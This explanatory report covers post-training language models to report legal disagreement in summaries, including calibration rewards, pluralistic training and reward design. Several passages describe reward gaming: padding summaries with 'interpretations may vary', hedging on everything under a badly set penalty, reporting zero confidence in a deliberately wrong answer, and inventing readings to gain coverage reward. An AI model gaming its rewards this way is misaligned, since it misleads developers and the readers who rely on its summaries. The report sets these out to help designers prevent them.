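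Before trusting a grader, the tester can give it summaries with known faults. The tester makes three copies of a summary that experts have approved, then removes the minority reading from one, attributes it to the wrong court in another, and adds a reading that nobody holds to the third. The share of these faults that the grader catches directly measures its usefulness. The tester should also include unaltered copies, because a grader that finds a fault in every summary would catch every planted fault.

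## Training models to keep disagreement in summaries

If tests show that a model's summaries leave out disputed readings, its developer can try to change this through *post-training*, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Post-training usually combines fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Developers could use either method to keep disagreement in summaries, but the usual versions push models toward one confident answer.

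### Why post-training favors one answer

The scores in reinforcement learning often come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If those people dislike hesitant wording, the reward model learns to score it lower. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in models and data from 2023 or earlier. They had an open reward model score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that began by stressing certainty scored 0.82, and answers that began with doubt scored −1.86. The raters whose choices trained that reward model also preferred uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones.

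The raters may have had a good reason, because a country normally has one capital and hesitation adds nothing to a correct answer. Legal summaries can also report a dispute without hesitant words. "Most federal appeals courts reject this reading" is a plain statement, and a reward model that penalizes "I'm not sure" might not penalize that sentence. The study didn't test such sentences.

Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models favored answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a study by Ulmer and others in which models tended to give helpful, decisive answers at the expense of expressing uncertainty.

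Automatic grading adds to the pressure to leave out disagreement. Developers often train reasoning models by giving 1 point for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other. Suppose the keyed answer to a certain kind of question is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If it answers A and B in those proportions, it averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If it always answers A, it averages 0.60. Training therefore moves it toward always answering A, and its answers then give no sign that B matches the key 40% of the time.

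Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured a side effect of this kind of grading. They trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on six others. Its accuracy on those six sets barely changed, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models before and after their developers' post-training, using seven datasets, most of which record the distribution of people's answers to a question. In 20 of the 21 comparisons, the post-trained model's probabilities were further from the target distribution. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance for Google's Gemma model rose from 0.094 to 0.270, where 0 means a perfect match.

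*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a more hopeful argument, that ordinary post-training is compatible with presenting several views because long conversational answers typically include a few. That may be true of a chatbot's essay on a political question, but a legal summary has much less room for several views.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that developers explicitly train models to handle ambiguity, for instance by sometimes rewarding a hedge over a decisive answer, but they don't test this. Deciding when to reward a hedge is difficult because a model's doubt about the law is different from disagreement among lawyers.

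### A model's doubt and lawyers' disagreement

A model can be confident that lawyers disagree. For example, if it has read the appeals courts' decisions on immigration detention, it has good reason to say firmly that the courts are divided. It can also be unsure about a point on which all lawyers agree, because it has seen little about a particular state's law.

| | Lawyers agree | Lawyers disagree |
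|---|---|---|
| The model has good evidence | State the rule: "The standard rate of VAT is 20 per cent." | State the dispute firmly: "Most federal appeals courts reject the government's reading, but a minority accept it." |
| The model has poor evidence | Admit the gap: "I could not confirm whether Maryland lets people who were partly at fault recover damages." | Admit the gap: "I found no decisions on this section, so I can't tell whether lawyers disagree about it." |

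If a developer rewards "the law is unclear" whenever the model has low confidence, the model will present its own uncertainty as a legal dispute, even in Maryland, where the rule is settled. Rewarding firm statements of one reading whenever the model has high confidence in the leading one will train it to omit disputes it could describe accurately.

A developer has to track separately how confident the model is that its account of the law is correct and what share of experts hold each reading. For example, a model could be 99% sure that experts are split 70 to 30.

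### Training a model to express its own doubt

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge according to how consistent their own answers are. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. Turn that share into a phrase from a fixed scale, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
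4. Add the phrase to the answer, and fine-tune the model on the results.

This needs no human labels. Eikema and colleagues scored the result with a measure from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). That paper had found that models of the time answered decisively even when they were uncertain. A score of 1 means that the wording matches the model's consistency, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. On trivia questions, training raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 0.52 to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. *MetaFaith* (2025) found gains of up to 0.2 from prompting, but no wording worked best for every model.

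This method would often train a model to express unwarranted certainty about contested law. It adds "It is certain" to the model's answers wherever they agree, even if the legal profession is evenly split. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model's answers can agree on most of the appeals that divided judges, at least at temperature 0. The method is better suited to the factual parts of a summary, such as the date of a decision.

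Damani and colleagues checked the model's confidence against an answer key instead. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and it receives the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to give is *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence accurately.

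The reward needs terms for both correctness and calibration. Damani and colleagues point out that a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an answer it expects to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

On questions like those in training, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. Its accuracy was 62.1%, and the other model's was 63.0%. On other kinds of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, better than the other model's 0.46 but still high. A model trained this way on trivia might therefore be poorly calibrated on statutes.

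In law, the effect of this reward depends on which question the developer asks the model. If the developer asks what a passage means and uses the majority reading as the answer key, the model learns to omit the minority view, as it would under any score based on a majority label. But if the developer asks whether courts disagree about the passage, the answer key can come from the legal record, and the model learns how reliable its own reports of a dispute are.

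### Training on every expert's answer

To learn the shares of experts behind each reading, a model needs the experts' separate answers. When it learns from labels, training usually minimizes the loss

−Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the share of labels for reading *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives it. If 70% of experts hold A and 30% hold B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. With a single majority label, it is lowest at 1.

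Unlike a tester, the developer doesn't need a large panel for every passage. Ten thousand passages, each interpreted by two experts, can teach a model how opinion tends to divide, as long as the developer keeps the experts' answers separate and the model doesn't memorize them. Sorensen and colleagues guard against memorization by training on the data only once.

Sorensen and colleagues built their training data from more than 40 sources in which answers naturally vary, such as opinion surveys. Each example describes a task and then gives several answers from the same person or source in random order. The model learns only from the answers, not from the descriptions or questions.

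They started from models that had not been post-trained. On the same 21 comparisons, their method brought the models closer to the target distribution in ten, made no significant difference in ten and made one worse. The resulting models had weaker general abilities than ordinary post-trained models and often ignored length instructions such as "In five words", which would be a serious fault in a summarizer.

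A model that matches the experts' shares can still write one-sided summaries. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper by Sorensen and others, distinguishes three goals:

- *Distributional pluralism*: the model's answers, taken together, match the distribution of views in a population.
- *Overton pluralism*: a response covers the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time.
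- *Steerable pluralism*: the model adopts a particular perspective on request.

If interpreters split 70/30 between two readings, a model trained for distributional pluralism could match that split by writing seven summaries that give only reading A and three that give only reading B. Each summary's reader would still see just one reading. Flagging or ranking the readings within a summary needs Overton pluralism, which presents the reasonable readings together. Steerable pluralism could help earlier, when a writer asks a model to read a passage first as a textualist and then as a purposivist.

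If each expert writes up only their own reading, a model trained on several reference summaries of each text learns to present one expert's reading at a time. The developer could instead ask every expert to report all the serious readings, so that the summaries differ in wording and order but cover the same readings. Another option is to merge the one-sided summaries into a single reference that reports how many experts held each reading.

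### Rewarding what readers learn from the text

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used a similar merging step, but on a model's own drafts. They had Llama 2, a small model from 2023, write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model merged these into one paragraph, with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared in the drafts. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the merged paragraphs.

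In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts.

After this training, readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the model's text than from the text of a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science questions. The model also attached confidence statements to claims in biographies, although its training included no biographies.

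For legal summaries, the merging step could use experts' summaries in place of the model's drafts, and the reader could be asked to predict which reading a randomly chosen expert holds. If 70% of experts hold reading A, a summary that leads the reader to give A a 70% chance gets an average log score of −0.61. The average falls to −0.69 if the summary gives a false impression of balance and the reader says 50%, and to −0.93 if it leads the reader to say 95%.

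This reward suits summaries better than a reward for stated confidence, because it depends on what readers conclude from the whole text. A summary that mentions a minority reading but makes it easy to miss would still score lower. The reward requires a simulated reader that interprets legal wording as people do. In Band and colleagues' trivia test, human and simulated readers gave similar results, but trivia doesn't contain legal phrases like "the better view".

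### Training for several answers at once

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three different answers to each question, with a confidence for each. Its reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences.

They tested it on medical cases in which the symptoms fit several conditions. The average number of correct diagnoses among three answers rose to 0.77, from 0.65 for a model that had learned to give one answer and was asked three times. Prompting the single-answer model to list three diagnoses produced only 0.49, so instructions were a poor substitute for training. But the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55% to 43%. A summary that ranks readings needs the right one at the top as well as good coverage, so this is a real cost. (On programming tasks, the first answer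 became more accurate.)

The model always gives three answers, so on a settled legal provision it would have to invent at least two readings. The reward does little to discourage this, because it barely penalizes a wrong answer given with near-zero confidence. The model also tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, even on a set of hard questions where the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A legal version should be able to give one reading when there is only one, and to leave some probability for a reading it hasn't found.

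Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded coverage directly. Their data describe everyday situations that raise questions of values, each with at least five perspectives. A model wrote most of these perspectives, and people reviewed them. The reward for a response adds up three parts:

- Up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that the response includes.
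- Up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of its perspectives that are distinct from one another.
- Up to 0.2 for following the required format.

After this training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 for coverage without being asked for several perspectives. When asked for them, the same model had scored 27.2 before training, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On a separate benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the best trained model (0.441 versus 0.428), so some of the trained models' advantage probably came from training on data like that in the first test.

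Fu and colleagues also removed the uniqueness reward. The model's responses then kept getting longer during training, because it could increase coverage by adding text. With the reward, their length leveled off. The unchecked growth is the closest measured parallel in these studies to a summarizer that learns to hedge everything.

The reward doesn't penalize a perspective that matches nothing in the references, as long as it differs from the others. In a legal summary, this would let the model invent readings without penalty. Every situation in the data also has at least five perspectives, so the model is never trained on a question with only one reasonable answer.

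Matching readings by similarity would also be risky, because opposing legal readings can differ by a single "not". Fu and colleagues found that shared words can make different perspectives look alike, and they masked common words to reduce the problem.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that defining the range of reasonable answers may be difficult. This is easier in law, because the threshold of support a reading must meet to be listed can define that range.

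### How a badly set penalty teaches blanket hedging

A reward for flagging disputes has to set a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose 20% of the passages in the training data are contested, and the developer uses these rewards:

| | Contested passage | Settled passage |
|---|---|---|
| The summary flags a dispute | +1 | −0.5 |
| The summary doesn't flag one | −1 | 0 |

Suppose 20% of passages are contested, and a model scores 1 for flagging a contested passage, −1 for missing one, −0.5 for flagging a settled passage, and 0 for leaving a settled passage unflagged. Always flagging and never flagging both average −0.2. A model that flags 80% of the contested passages and 10% of the settled ones averages 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, so with these numbers it scores higher than either blanket strategy.

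The result changes if the developer sets a different penalty for an invented dispute.

| Behavior | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | +0.12 | −0.20 | −3.80 |
| Never flag | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Catch 80%, with 10% false alarms | +0.11 | +0.08 | −0.28 |

With a penalty of 0.1, a model that flags everything as disputed scores slightly higher than a careful one, so training would teach models to hedge on everything. The careful model scores lower than one that never mentions a dispute if the penalty is 5.

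A short calculation shows where the model's threshold lies. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is contested, given what the model knows, and let *k* be the penalty for an invented dispute. Flagging earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, and silence earns −*p*. Flagging is therefore better when

*p* > *k* / (2 + *k*)

A penalty of 0.1 gives a threshold of about 5%, 0.5 gives 20%, and 5 gives about 71%. The developer can choose the threshold that suits the reader and calculate the penalty from it. A lawyer who will check every flag might want a low threshold, while a higher one might be better for a member of the public who can't check any.

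Training sets also need enough settled passages, for the same reason that tests do. If a developer fills the training set with famous disputes, so that 60% of the passages are contested, a model that always flags disagreement averages +0.40 even with the penalty of 0.5, while the careful model averages +0.34.

The penalty for inventing disputes can also end up too low by accident. A human rater who has the table of readings can easily spot a missing dispute, but a rater without the table may be unable to show that "lawyers may disagree about this" is false, and will tend to let it pass.

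If a model gets a +1 reward for noting disagreement, it could earn the reward by adding "interpretations may vary" to every sentence. The developer should give the reward only when the summary states the competing readings correctly and names a court, agency or scholar that supports each one.

### What has been tried on legal text

None of these training studies reports results for legal summaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss legal interpretation, but they ran no training experiment. Xu and colleagues trained a model on legal text, but it predicted violations rather than writing summaries.

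| Training method | Material in the published tests | Labels a legal version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges matched to the model's consistency | Trivia questions | None, but it can't detect disputes among experts |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | General knowledge, science and mathematics | Whether each passage is contested |
| Training on every person's answer | Opinion surveys, reviews and number games | Each expert's own reading |
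| Reward for readers' forecasts | Trivia, science and biographies | Each expert's own reading, with summaries to merge |
| Reward for several answers | Diagnosis, questions with missing evidence, and code | A table of readings for each passage |
| Reward for coverage | Everyday situations and political questions | A table of readings for each passage, including settled ones |

The models trained in these studies had at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Larger models may need less training to report a dispute, or they may need more because their existing tendencies are harder to change.

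The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle. Fu and colleagues used 12,000 examples for reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues used 20,000, and Puri and colleagues used 25,000 for the medical task. The French collection that Floro and colleagues annotated has only 1,015 pairs, and only about 1,200 of the pairs in Xu and colleagues' data have split votes. If a lawyer needed an hour to make each table of readings, 12,000 tables would take about six years of full-time work. A model could draft tables from majority opinions and dissents for lawyers to check. This would cost less but cover only litigated questions.

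Training also fixes a model's knowledge at a particular date, so a model could go on flagging the tariff dispute after the Supreme Court had settled it. Training the model to use a dated table of readings in its prompt is safer than having it memorize which passages are contested. The training data can then include the same passage twice, with tables from before and after a ruling, and the correct summary changes with the table.

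This is also the easiest kind of training to grade. The model doesn't have to discover the dispute, and a grader can check whether the summary includes the readings marked in the table, attributes them correctly and adds no others. Du and colleagues' medical results suggest that training could help, since explicit rules reduced their models' overstatements but didn't eliminate them. A developer could begin with a few hundred tables and compare the trained model with the same model following written instructions. If the instructions work just as well, the training isn't worth doing.
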